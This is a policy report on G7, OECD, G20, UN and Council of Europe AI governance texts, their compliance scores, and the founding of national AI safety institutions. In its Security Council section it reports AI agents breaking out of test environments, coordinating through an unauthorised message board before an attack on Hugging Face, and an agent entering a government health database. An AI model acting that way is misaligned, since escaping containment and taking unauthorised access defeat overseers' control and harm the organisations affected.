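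Developing countries mostly want a share of the technology and a voice in the rules. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Iraq called for meaningful steps to address unequal infrastructure and skills. In September 2026, President Lula of Brazil went further and accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Panel, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But many of these governments also stress their sovereignty, which may make them wary of a strong global regulator.

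In its Geneva statement, the EU defended the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. President Macron of France made the argument most relevant to safety institutions. He told the General Assembly that "we must build the capacity to audit these models" instead of depending on a few private actors. A country can build that capacity at home with or without global governance, so the American objection does not really apply to his argument.

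The American position matters more than one vote out of 193, because the United Nations cannot make the leading American developers cooperate with a resolution their government opposed.

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. On 23 September France, which chaired the Security Council that month, convened ministers to discuss AI and international security. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

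Recent incidents made the subject hard to dismiss. Shortly before the meeting, the Scientific Panel published a brief on the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Panel, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board before the attack. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

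The Council's task is peace and security, so France had to explain why this was its business. France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise that they could use for peaceful or harmful ends in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This argument also explains how Bengio could brief the Council although the Panel may not deal with military AI, because a civilian model that helps an attacker is still a security problem.

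The speakers from outside government were fairly specific. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives these proposals:

| Speaker | What they proposed |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Panel | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels for warning of new vulnerabilities |
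| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and systems that let states evaluate frontier AI |

Safety institutions already do, or could do, much of this work. Altman and Amodei's support for the proposed standards is useful, but they have a stake in them because the standards would cover their companies. Common standards would also spare large developers from having to meet a different test in every country. Altman did concede that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

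Governments disagreed about how to govern AI. 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that France wanted common rules within the UN framework and a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent. Fu Cong of China called for equal weight on development and security. Michael Kratsios of the United States said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but wanted each state to decide its own controls and only governments to take part in the talks. On national control, Russia's position was closer to that of the United States than to that of France.

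### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

In September, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he added a deadline, urging member states to develop the framework within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another's mistakes.

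The next day Guterres took the proposal to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that the proposal would include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people came to trust because governments held the makers to account. Accountability in all three rests on binding law and inspectors with legal powers, which the UN's AI texts do not provide.

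In the same speech, Guterres again called for negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons and insisted that only humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. These demands concern military AI, so they are separate from the work of the Panel and the Dialogue.

The proposal is much more specific about testing than anything the Assembly has adopted, but it is only a request. Member states would have to negotiate and adopt the framework, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. American opposition makes a strong version unlikely within a year. A narrower agreement on reporting incidents looks more realistic, because Bengio and Altman both asked for one, and the United States and China have already made a limited deal on AI incidents.

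Participants in the Bridgetown summit also wanted countries, especially developing ones, to have stronger institutions for dealing with AI risks, and they proposed shared regional pools of the chips that AI needs. Their call for stronger institutions is closer to a request for national safety institutions than anything in the General Assembly's four texts. It came three years after Britain founded the first such institution.

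## How do the G7, G20, OECD and UN texts compare?

The texts cover similar ground, but the G7 wrote its Code of Conduct for developers, the G20 and the United Nations wrote mainly for governments, and the OECD wrote for both. The table compares the main texts but omits the G20's 2019 AI principles because ministers took them from the OECD. The last row, included for comparison, is a treaty that the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature in Vilnius. It is the only text that can legally bind a state.

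| Text | Addressed to | Risks it names | Testing before release | What governments should set up | Status | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Code of Conduct, 2023 | Developers of the most advanced AI | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying models, bias, disinformation and others | Yes, by the developer and independent outsiders | Nothing | Voluntary | Optional company reports, which the OECD does not verify |
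| G7 ministers' declaration, May 2026 | Mainly the G7 governments | Design flaws, cyberattacks, chemical, biological and radiological misuse | Not mentioned | Talks on comparing risk assessments | Non-binding | The same company reports |
| OECD Recommendation, revised 2024 | Governments and everyone who builds or runs AI | Misuse, undue harm, bias, disinformation, breaches of rights | Only as one phase of a system's life, each of which needs risk management | Controlled environments for trying out AI, if they see fit | Non-binding | A committee reports to the OECD Council |
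| UN resolution on safe AI, 2024 | States and other stakeholders | Discrimination, loss of privacy, unequal access, accidents, malicious use | Encouraged, with no named tester | Rules and governance frameworks | Non-binding | No check on individual states |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, 2024 | Mainly states | Gaps between countries, bias | Only as a stage in a system's life | Joint laboratories and training centres | Non-binding | No check on individual states |
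| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Mainly states | AI risks in general | No commitment | A UN scientific panel and an annual dialogue | Non-binding | No check on individual states |
| G20 Carolina Principles, 2026 | G20 governments | None by name | Trials of whether a product works | Regulatory sandboxes and test facilities | Non-binding | None |
| Council of Europe Convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Required "where appropriate" | Independent oversight, through a new or existing body | Binding once in force | Reports to a conference of the parties |

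### A model that may help with cyberattacks

Suppose a Japanese company wants to release a model that writes software next month, but its engineers suspect that the model can also break into corporate networks. Japan belongs to all four bodies, so each text has some bearing on the company or its government.

The company has the most to do under the G7's Code, which gives Japan's government no task of its own. Under Action 1 the company should test for this ability before release and reduce any risk it finds. It need not remove the ability, since the G7 accepted that offensive skills can help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The company could therefore keep them for security firms it has vetted and block them for everyone else. Under Action 3 it should publish its red-teaming results, and under Action 4 it should share more sensitive findings with the authorities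 where appropriate. Under Action 6 it should protect the model's weights, because a thief could use them to remove the block. If the danger remained substantial after all this, the Code's introduction would count against releasing the model at all.

The OECD's duties are broader and vaguer. Under clause 1.2(b), the company should have state-of-the-art safeguards against intentional misuse, which includes using the model to hack. Under clause 1.4(a), the model should pose no unreasonable security risk even under foreseeable misuse. Clause 1.5(c) requires systematic risk management in every phase, including testing. A company that tested thoroughly under the Code would probably satisfy all three clauses, but one that ran no cyber test could claim it had managed the risk another way, such as by screening its customers.

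Whether a company can follow clause 1.4(b), on overriding or retiring a harmful system, depends on how it releases the model. It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published.

The OECD provision relevant to Japan's government is clause 2.3(b), on reviewing rules and "assessment mechanisms" for AI. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* explains that consumer protection and similar laws already define unreasonable safety risks, and that governments must decide how far those laws apply to AI. This is useful for a faulty household robot but less so for a network attack, because consumer law mostly protects the buyer, and the victim of an attack is usually someone else.

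The UN resolution on safe AI is close to the Code in substance. Under its item on testing, Japan should encourage people to look for risks before deployment, and under the next item, ways for outsiders to report misuse afterwards. These items follow the order of the Code's first two actions. The United States, a G7 member, led the resolution less than five months after the G7 leaders welcomed the Code. According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, the Assembly also called on states and stakeholders to "refrain from or cease the use of" systems that pose undue risks to human rights. "Stakeholders" would include the company, but the clause is about using a system, and somebody would have to argue that a break-in by one of the model's customers is a human rights risk of the model itself.

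The other two UN texts hardly affect the release. Under the resolution on capacity-building, Japan might train network defenders in poorer countries, who will face the same attacks with fewer staff. If Japan allowed sales only to allied countries, that could be hard to reconcile with the resolution's passage on a non-discriminatory business environment. Under the Compact, the UN's scientific Panel could use the company's test results as evidence if the company published them.

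Under the G20's Carolina Principles, the work falls to Japan's government. Aim III.1 is to apply existing sector rules where appropriate. Hacking is already a crime in most countries, but criminal law generally punishes the attacker after the attack and may not cover a company that releases a capable tool. If Japan found such a gap, aim III.2 would allow a new rule, and aim III.3 would let regulators work out a path where existing frameworks "do not fit neatly". Under aim III.6, officials should also consider what software firms would lose if the model were released late.

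Japan could also test the model in a supervised trial under aims II.1 and II.3. The G20 ministers had feasibility and performance in mind, and a model that broke into every practice network would do very well on both.

The G7 ministers' May 2026 declaration at least mentions malicious cyber activity, and the company could describe its precautions in a report to the OECD. The ministers also promoted AI openness, which matters if the company is considering publishing the weights. They wanted clearer language about degrees of openness and clarity in managing the risks, but they did not address whether a model like this one should stay closed.

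### Developers or states, and which dangers

A company can follow the Code without its government's help, and the Code requires nothing of governments that praise it. The Carolina Principles have the opposite weakness, because they don't tell developers how to behave. The OECD covers both governments and developers, but it doesn't connect their roles. Under the Code, the Japanese company should share worrying findings with public authorities where appropriate, but none of the non-binding texts, including the Code, sets out what an authority should do with them. A ministry could therefore read the company's report, take no action and still meet every commitment in the table.

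The dangers each text names correspond fairly closely to the group's membership. Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa point out in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that most companies that build advanced AI are in G7 countries, and the G7's texts are the ones that name weapons and cyberattacks. Most UN members have no such company, and they put more emphasis on rights, access to the technology and development. The G20 ministers focused mainly on investment and adoption.

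This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves out China, which has leading developers of its own and no part in the Code. Of the texts in the table, only the UN and G20 ones are open to China, and they mention neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The smallest group therefore gives the fullest treatment to the risks that cross borders most easily.

A better test of a provision's strength than its level of detail is whether an outsider could tell if somebody had followed it. The Carolina Principles, for example, go into detail even on grant paperwork. An outsider can see whether the Japanese company has published a transparency report with its red-teaming results, as Action 3 recommends, but could hardly tell whether it had applied the OECD's "systematic risk management approach", or whether an official had considered the downsides of delay. By this test the Code is stronger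 than the other texts, despite its "as appropriate" clauses.

### From "safe" to "secure" and "reliable"

In October 2023, G7 leaders wanted "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems". The UN General Assembly used the same three adjectives in the title of its March 2024 resolution. By May 2026, G7 ministers had changed the wording to "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI", and in September the G20 ministers wrote "secure, reliable, trustworthy".

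The nouns that the adjectives describe also changed, from AI systems in 2023 to "deployment and adoption" in the Carolina Principles, which add the adjective "widespread". "Trustworthy" now describes how a technology is adopted, which is not quite the same as saying that the technology itself is trustworthy.

Taken literally, the new words don't cover whether a model helps people do harm. Suppose nobody has tampered with the Japanese company's model, and it writes working attack code every time a customer asks. The model is secure in that sense, and it is reliable, but few people would call it safe. "Responsible" doesn't cover this either, since it usually describes the people who build or use a system.

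But officials use the words more loosely. In their 2026 texts, the G7 ministers and the French chair used "secure" and "security" for design flaws, biological weapons and loss of control, none of which requires an intruder. The OECD describes robustness, security and safety as "interlinked" in the explanation of its principle.

The G7 ministers also still used the older word when writing about children online. Their May declaration called for "a safer and more secure digital space for minors". The United Nations has kept the whole 2023 phrase, which appears in the August 2025 resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue and was a theme of the Geneva meeting in July 2026. The G7 and the G20 have changed their wording, but not all other bodies have followed.

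Most of the change between the G7 texts looks like diplomatic wording. The May declaration omits a few dangers that the Code lists, including nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. But a ministerial declaration on four themes has less room for a list of risks than a code for developers, and loss of control reappeared within five months, in the French chair's statement.

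The G20 case is different because the text drops the substance of safety as well as the word. The Carolina Principles name no danger that could be tested for, and their trials are about performance. "Secure, reliable, trustworthy" fairly describes a text about getting products into use.

Diplomatic wording has some practical effect because officials quote agreed texts when they ask for money. An official could easily quote "secure" when seeking funds to study whether models can hack a bank, but would find "safe" much more useful when seeking funds to study whether models deceive their developers.

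### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 countries and the European Union as signatories. They include Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026. China, India, Russia and Brazil have not signed, and neither have Australia, Kenya, Singapore or South Korea, which all have safety institutions.

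Only the European Union has ratified the Convention, on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls it the first party, but the treaty is not yet in force. Article 30 requires five signatories to ratify, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so the Convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. Three months must then pass, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the last required ratification came in December 2026, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

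If the treaty were in force for Japan, Article 16(2)(g) would oblige the government to adopt measures that require testing, where appropriate, before a system is first used and again after significant changes. This is stronger than anything in the non-binding texts because the duty falls on a state. However, the measures concern effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so they would clearly cover an attack on an election computer but might not cover the theft of a rival firm's designs.

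The treaty's rule for private companies is looser than its rule for public authorities. Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to address the risks from private companies but lets it choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's main obligations to companies, and the European Union will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose the alternative, "other appropriate measures". Japan has made no declaration on the Dutch list. It could arguably also choose the alternative and count the voluntary G7 code among its measures, in which case the binding treaty would be applied to companies partly through a non-binding text.

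The Convention excludes national defence, so it would not cover a hacking model that the Japanese company kept for Japan's armed forces. A party also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt, unless testing them could interfere with rights.

Article 26 comes closest to requiring an institution. Each party must establish or designate at least one independent mechanism to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A government could choose an existing human rights or data protection authority, or its safety institution. The safety institution would probably need new powers first, and its job under the treaty would be to oversee compliance, not to test frontier models.

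The treaty's follow-up provisions are modest for a binding agreement. Parties report to a joint conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the treaty creates no court to hear them. Any party can leave with about three to four months' notice.

Experts disagree about how demanding the treaty is. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think it "sets a high bar". Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, published by the think tank Carnegie Europe, reports the criticism that it is a set of minimum standards with few obligations, and adds that it lacks robust reporting and enforcement. For the hacking model, Csernatoni's account is more accurate, since nearly every relevant duty is qualified. The treaty is more demanding on remedies, because people whose rights an AI system has violated must be able to complain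 to an authority. The legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the treaty's principles could also help to interpret and develop human rights standards over time.

### Do so many texts help?

The case for overlap is that wording agreed in one place makes agreement easier in the next. The definition of an AI system is good evidence for this. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the Convention, which opened for signature ten months later, contains nearly the same wording. The Council of Europe confirms in its explanatory report that the negotiators took the OECD's principles into account. The G7 also took the Code's passage on tracing "datasets, processes, and decisions" nearly verbatim from the OECD.

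Overlap also lets governments accept ideas from a body they don't belong to, as China and India did when the G20 took up the OECD's principles in 2019. It could also lower companies' costs. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the Code with national AI rules across the G7 and found "a high degree of interoperability", which could spare developers from proving the same thing several times. They also note that the Code builds on policies G7 members already had, which explains part of this interoperability. They still want the G7 to develop a common vocabulary for AI governance, which the changing adjectives suggest it needs.

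The argument against having many texts is that everyone can choose the least demanding one. Csernatoni argues that without binding enforcement, companies can "pick and choose which guidelines to follow", and warns of a race to the bottom. The same reasoning applies to governments. If Japan decided not to examine the hacking model, it could cite the Carolina Principles on the harm caused by delay and point to its support for the UN resolution as proof that it takes safety seriously.

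Csernatoni proposes keeping the various bodies but having each specialise. The Council of Europe would work on human rights, the United Nations on unequal access, and the AI summits on fast-moving, high-risk technology, with formal coordination between them. The bodies have partly specialised this way on their own, but without formal coordination.

The objection has limits, because none of the four bodies' texts is binding and a government that wants to do nothing already can. The texts also seldom contradict one another. Nothing in the Carolina Principles stops Japan from testing the model, and an official who wanted to test it could cite the Code and the UN resolution in support. A weaker text does provide political cover, which matters most when ministries disagree. Csernatoni names no company that dropped a stricter code for a looser one, so that part of the argument is still a plausible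 prediction.

The United States provides better evidence about governments. Under President Biden, it led the UN resolution on safe AI and signed the Convention. Under President Trump, it proposed the Carolina Principles, which mention neither safety nor AI. Csernatoni had warned in October 2024 that the American election could lead signatories to change direction. The United States has done so by leaving the Convention unratified and putting its effort into a text that suits it better, without having to renounce either earlier text.

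## How can a non-binding text change what a government does, and how would we know?

A non-binding text can affect policy because officials, critics, lawyers and foreign governments can use it. Finding out whether they did is harder. The best-known measure, a compliance score from the University of Toronto, tracks whether governments did what they promised, but not why.

### Four routes to influence

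Officials can use a non-binding text as a mandate at home. In May 2023, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up talks on generative AI by the end of the year, and the ministers completed the Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December. An official who needed staff for this work could tell the finance ministry that the head of government had already promised it. This argument can work without public attention, but not if a new government no longer cares about the promise.

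Outsiders can use a text to compare governments and criticise them. Development aid is a documented case outside AI. In 2007 the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) restated a promise to increase aid to Africa, together with other donors, by $25 billion a year by 2010. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), the Toronto researchers' guide to scoring, includes this promise as an example. Because the promise included an amount and a date, anyone could check progress. In 2008 the G8 published its first reports on how members were carrying out past commitments, according to ADBI, the Asian Development Bank's research institute. A year later it agreed the terms for a permanent working group, which has produced a full report every three years. The aid promises therefore led to regular public reporting, though this does not prove that the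 reporting increased aid. The AI texts contain no such amounts, and the G7's AI reporting scheme covers companies that volunteer, not governments.

Lawyers and regulators can borrow a text's wording. Japan put the Hiroshima principles directly into its AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. Private contracts can also incorporate such texts, according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. If a hospital's contract requires its supplier to follow the G7's Code of Conduct, a court can enforce that requirement. A judge deciding whether a developer was careless might also look at the Code to see what careful developers do. But there is no guarantee that a text will be borrowed. Canada's proposed AI law looked like a good way to turn the Code into binding rules, but the bill lapsed in January 2025.

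Finally, governments copy one another, which political scientists call policy diffusion. Some copy a policy because it worked elsewhere, others because a country they respect has it or because they fear falling behind. A text can speed this up by giving officials a template, so they don't have to design their own. But the most useful template for a safety institution is another institution. A minister who wants to set one up can ask the British government how many testers it hired and how it persuades companies to share their AI models, details the minister would not find in the G7, OECD, G20 or UN texts.

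### How the Toronto scores work

The G7 Research Group, a volunteer network of scholars, students and professionals, has scored G7 promises every year since 1996. A sister group does the same for the G20. For recent G7 summits, the analysts picked 20 promises and searched public sources for what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for keeping a promise fully or almost fully, 0 for partial or unfinished work, and −1 for failing or doing the opposite. The analysts average these scores and convert the average to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100.

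*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave the leaders' promise on peace and stability in the Middle East a score of 81%. Six of the eight members kept the promise, Japan kept it partly and the United States failed to keep it. Each member scores 1 for keeping a promise, 0 for keeping it partly and −1 for failing, so the scores add up to 5 and average 0.625. Converting that average to a percentage gives (0.625 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100, or 81%.

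The percentage is easily mistaken for the share of members that kept the promise, which in this example is 75%, not 81%. A score of 50% could mean that every member partly kept the promise, or that half kept it fully and half did not keep it at all.

The analysts also need to decide what counts as a promise. Under the Global Governance Program's manual, "commit", "pledge" and "agree" indicate a promise, but "welcome" does not and "call on" usually does not. The G7 leaders only welcomed the Hiroshima texts and called on developers to follow the Code, so under the manual's rules they committed themselves to very little. None of the published AI scores covers the Code.

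Vague promises are harder to score. At Pittsburgh in 2009, G20 leaders promised to phase out fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term, which people understood to mean five or six years, but they set no end date. The scorers therefore accepted slow progress until 2014, then gave +1 only to members that had finished or would finish very soon. The scorers had to set this deadline themselves, so a government could have disputed it.

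The manual also ranks domestic actions from weak to strong. Mentioning a promise in a speech is the weakest of nine steps, and enforcing it through fines or prison is the strongest. Creating a new office is in the middle, above providing money and below launching a programme or changing the law. A new safety institution would therefore count as a fairly substantial action if it helped to keep a promise the leaders had made.

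### The scores for AI

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) lists four AI promises from G7 summits between 2018 and 2023, with an average compliance score of 92%. The G7's average for all subjects since it began is 78%. The table adds the two AI promises scored after the 2025 summit and the one from the G20's New Delhi summit, whose score comes from the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra 2024).

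| Summit | What the leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Charlevoix, 2018 | Retraining for workers | 75% |
| G7 Biarritz, 2019 | Sharing AI research and good practice | 100% |
| G7 Cornwall, 2021 | Rallying partners around an open, human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| G7 Hiroshima, 2023 | Setting up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |
| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | Cooperating on AI and discussing its international governance | 100% |
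| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Investing in AI adoption by smaller firms | 88% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Using AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group, concludes from the high average that what leaders promise together "their governments then do back home". Four promises are weak evidence for that conclusion, since Kirton counts 57 that G7 leaders made on AI between 2018 and 2024. The main scoring report on the Hiroshima summit, *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024), covers 20 of that summit's 653 promises. None of the 20 concerns the Hiroshima AI Process, so the 100% in the table apparently comes from a separate assessment.

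None of the scored promises required a government to test a model or set up a body to do so. The closest G7 summit promise, made at Apulia in June 2024, committed the leaders to "deepening coordination between our respective institutes and offices focused on AI". But the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) scored a different AI promise, about AI at work. In 2025, only eight of the 47 promises in the leaders' statement on AI for prosperity mentioned any risks.

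Averages also change a good deal depending on which promises are counted. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, gives 91% for the AI, quantum and digital promises of 2025, which matches the average of six scores, only two of them for AI. The same article gives 74% for the G7's AI and quantum promises of 2018 and 2025 together, which is hard to reconcile with 75% for 2018 and 91% for 2025. The 74% may cover digital promises more broadly, since *G7 France*, a volume on the Evian summit, gives the same figure as the average for 22 digital promises.

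The G20's record on AI is even more limited. The G20 Research Group counted 174 promises by the leaders at Rio de Janeiro in 2024, including five in the section on AI. The digital promise that the group scored for compliance was about the transparency of online platforms. Its interim score was 55%, compared with 95% for the New Delhi promise on AI at the same stage.

### Why a high score can mean little

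The New Delhi promise was easy to keep. To get full marks (+1), a member had to do something to support both cooperation and discussion, but spoken support could count and the action did not have to be new. All 20 members, including Russia and China, got +1. Eight of them now belong to the international network of safety institutions, so the score can't help explain why some governments founded such bodies and others didn't.

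Setting up the Hiroshima AI Process was not much harder, since members mainly had to join talks that Japan was already organising. Political scientists similarly object that states tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance can be a sign of modest promises.

The manual also gives full marks to a government that had already done everything a promise required, as long as it does not reverse course. If the G7 promised tomorrow that every member would have a safety institution, Britain would score +1 for keeping the one it opened in 2023. That score would be a fair measure of whether Britain kept the promise, but the promise would have played no part in the institution's founding.

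The same action can also count as evidence of compliance with several texts. In the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024), the evidence for the United States includes the Hiroshima texts, the Bletchley Declaration, the UN resolution on safe AI and the announcement of the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023. The scorers do not claim that a G20 sentence about promoting discussion led Washington to found the institute, and that conclusion would be far-fetched. An analyst scoring a G7 or Bletchley promise on AI risk could count the same announcement.

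For some countries, most of the evidence is that they signed other texts. The interim report gave Argentina only a partial score, and the main evidence of cooperation was its support for the UN resolution. The final report raised the score to +1, adding that Argentina had joined the Hiroshima Friends Group and taken part in adopting the Council of Europe's treaty. A government can thus keep a promise made in one forum by endorsing texts from others, without changing anything at home.

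Other features of the method push scores down. If analysts search everywhere and find no evidence, the member gets −1, so a government that publishes little may look worse than it is. The usual one-year window is also short for setting up a public body, which may need a budget, a director and sometimes a new law. The scorers do record failures, such as the G7's 2025 promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, which scored only 31%.

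The scores are therefore a reasonable record of whether governments acted as they said they would, but they were never meant to prove that a promise caused an action. The manual does not require a strict causal link between the two, and warns that establishing one takes "detailed process-tracing", or following a decision step by step to see what led to it.

### Agreement is not influence

National rules can match an international text even if the text did not influence them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found a close match between the Code and the G7 members' rules, but the Code drew on policies those members already had.

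The dates of the national documents show the difficulty. G7 leaders welcomed the Code on 30 October 2023.

| National or EU document | Date | What a match with the Code could mean |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | The Code's drafters may have borrowed from it |
| British guidance on frontier AI safety | Just before the Bletchley summit of November 2023 | Officials probably worked on both at the same time |
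| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | April 2024 | Japan adopted the Hiroshima principles |
| EU AI Act | Draft in 2021, publication in July 2024 | Influence could have gone either way, or both texts had a common source |

Japan is the clearest case of influence, but some of what it adopted from the principles may have been its own policy. Japan chaired the G7 while members negotiated the principles, so its officials had more opportunity than most to put their own ideas into them.

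The other documents may also share a common source. The same researchers and companies could have recommended testing models before release to Washington, Brussels and the G7. If so, Washington and Brussels would have agreed even if the G7 had never met.

Compatible rules are useful to companies whichever text came first. But a non-binding text has influenced a government only if the government would have acted differently without it, and comparing the wording can't establish that.

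### Four tests for a safety institution

Since no score covers the founding of safety institutions, the evidence has to come from the institutions themselves. Four questions are useful:

- Did the government found the institution after the text?
- Does the founding document cite the text?
- Did the institution receive tasks that the text calls for?
- Do countries that endorsed the text found such institutions more often than others?

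Timing can rule out influence but can't prove it. If a government founded an institution before anyone started drafting a text, the text did not cause the founding. If the government acted during the drafting, the text may still have influenced it, because officials see drafts months before the public does. Every national safety institution was founded after the OECD's 2019 principles, so timing can't rule out that text's influence on any of them. It also can't separate the influence of the Hiroshima texts from that of the Bletchley summit, since any institution founded later came after both.

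A citation is more direct evidence. If a law, cabinet decision or ministerial speech that sets up an institution names the Hiroshima process, officials knew about the process and thought that mentioning it would help. But they may have added the reference afterwards to make their decision look more respectable. The place of the citation helps to tell the difference. A general phrase in the preamble about supporting international efforts is weak evidence of influence, while a clause that makes the institution responsible for promoting the Code is strong evidence. If the document mentions the Bletchley summit repeatedly and the G7 only once, the summit probably had more influence. A missing citation proves little, since a minister may prefer to present the institution as a national idea.

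The usefulness of the third test depends on how unusual the task is. The Code recommends testing models for cyber and biological dangers, but so did others at the time, and Britain's institute was soon doing it. A new institution could have taken this task from any of them. It would be much stronger evidence if a government told its institution to help companies fill in the OECD's questionnaire on the Code, because that job hardly exists outside the Hiroshima process. Tasks can also reveal influence that timing would not, because a government may found an institution for its own reasons and give it work from a G7 text two years later.

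Only the fourth test compares countries that endorsed a text with countries that did not. It can't be used for the UN's AI resolutions, because the General Assembly adopted them without a vote and no country is on record against them. It works better for the Friends Group, which some countries have joined and others have not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 70 members (14%) had a safety institution, compared with two of 120 other countries (under 2%). The members might also be richer, have more AI companies or be closer to Britain and the United States, and any of these could explain both why they joined and why they founded an institution.

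A fairer comparison would match each member with a similar country outside the Friends Group, but good matches are scarce because only about a dozen institutions exist worldwide and most rich democracies are already in the group. A government that founded its institution before joining should also not count as a success for the group.

An institution that passed all four tests would be good but not conclusive evidence of influence. A government that wanted an institution because Britain had one could still found it after the Hiroshima texts, cite them, take tasks from them and belong to the Friends Group. To rule this out, a researcher would need cabinet papers, budget requests or frank interviews in which officials explained why they wanted the institution. Governments seldom release such papers within three years, so most of the available evidence is what they chose to publish.

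## Did the principles lead governments to found safety institutions?

The principles mostly did not lead governments to found safety institutions. Britain was already funding a team to study advanced AI before the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, and governments that founded institutions later usually cited Britain, the United States or the AI safety summits. Japan is the most likely case of G7 influence, but the evidence is mixed.

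The table shows when each government acted and what it, or a close observer, tied the decision to.

| Founder | When | Legal basis or host | Early money or staff | What the founding was tied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Taskforce in April 2023, institute on 2 November 2023 | Government decision; science ministry | £100 million | Bletchley summit |
| United States | Announced on 1 November 2023, leader named in February 2024 | Government decision; NIST, the standards agency | $10 million in 2024, about 30 staff | President's order of October 2023 |
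| Japan | 14 February 2024 | Prime minister's instruction; IPA, a public technology agency | About 30 staff, some part-time | British and American institutes |
| Singapore | Early 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | – | Partnership with Britain's institute |
| European Union | Early 2024 | European Commission; AI Act | About 50 staff planned for its safety unit | The EU's own law |
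| Canada | Funding pledged in April 2024 | Federal government | C$50 million | – |
| South Korea | Made official in May 2024 | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | $1.8 million a year for work on AI-generated content | Seoul summit |
| France | Research partnership in May 2024, national institute in January 2025 | Two public research bodies, LNE and Inria | – | Paris summit |
| Kenya | Joined the Network in 2024 | No institute announced by then | – | The Network |
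| Australia | Joined the Network in 2024, announced an institute in November 2025 | National government | A$2.2 million a year for work on AI-generated content | The Network |
| India | Announced in January 2025 | National AI programme, working through universities | – | National AI programme |

Many of these details come from CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a survey of the Network's members just before their first meeting, so some budgets and staff numbers will have changed. The bodies planned much the same work, but only the EU's also enforces a law.

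### Britain acted first

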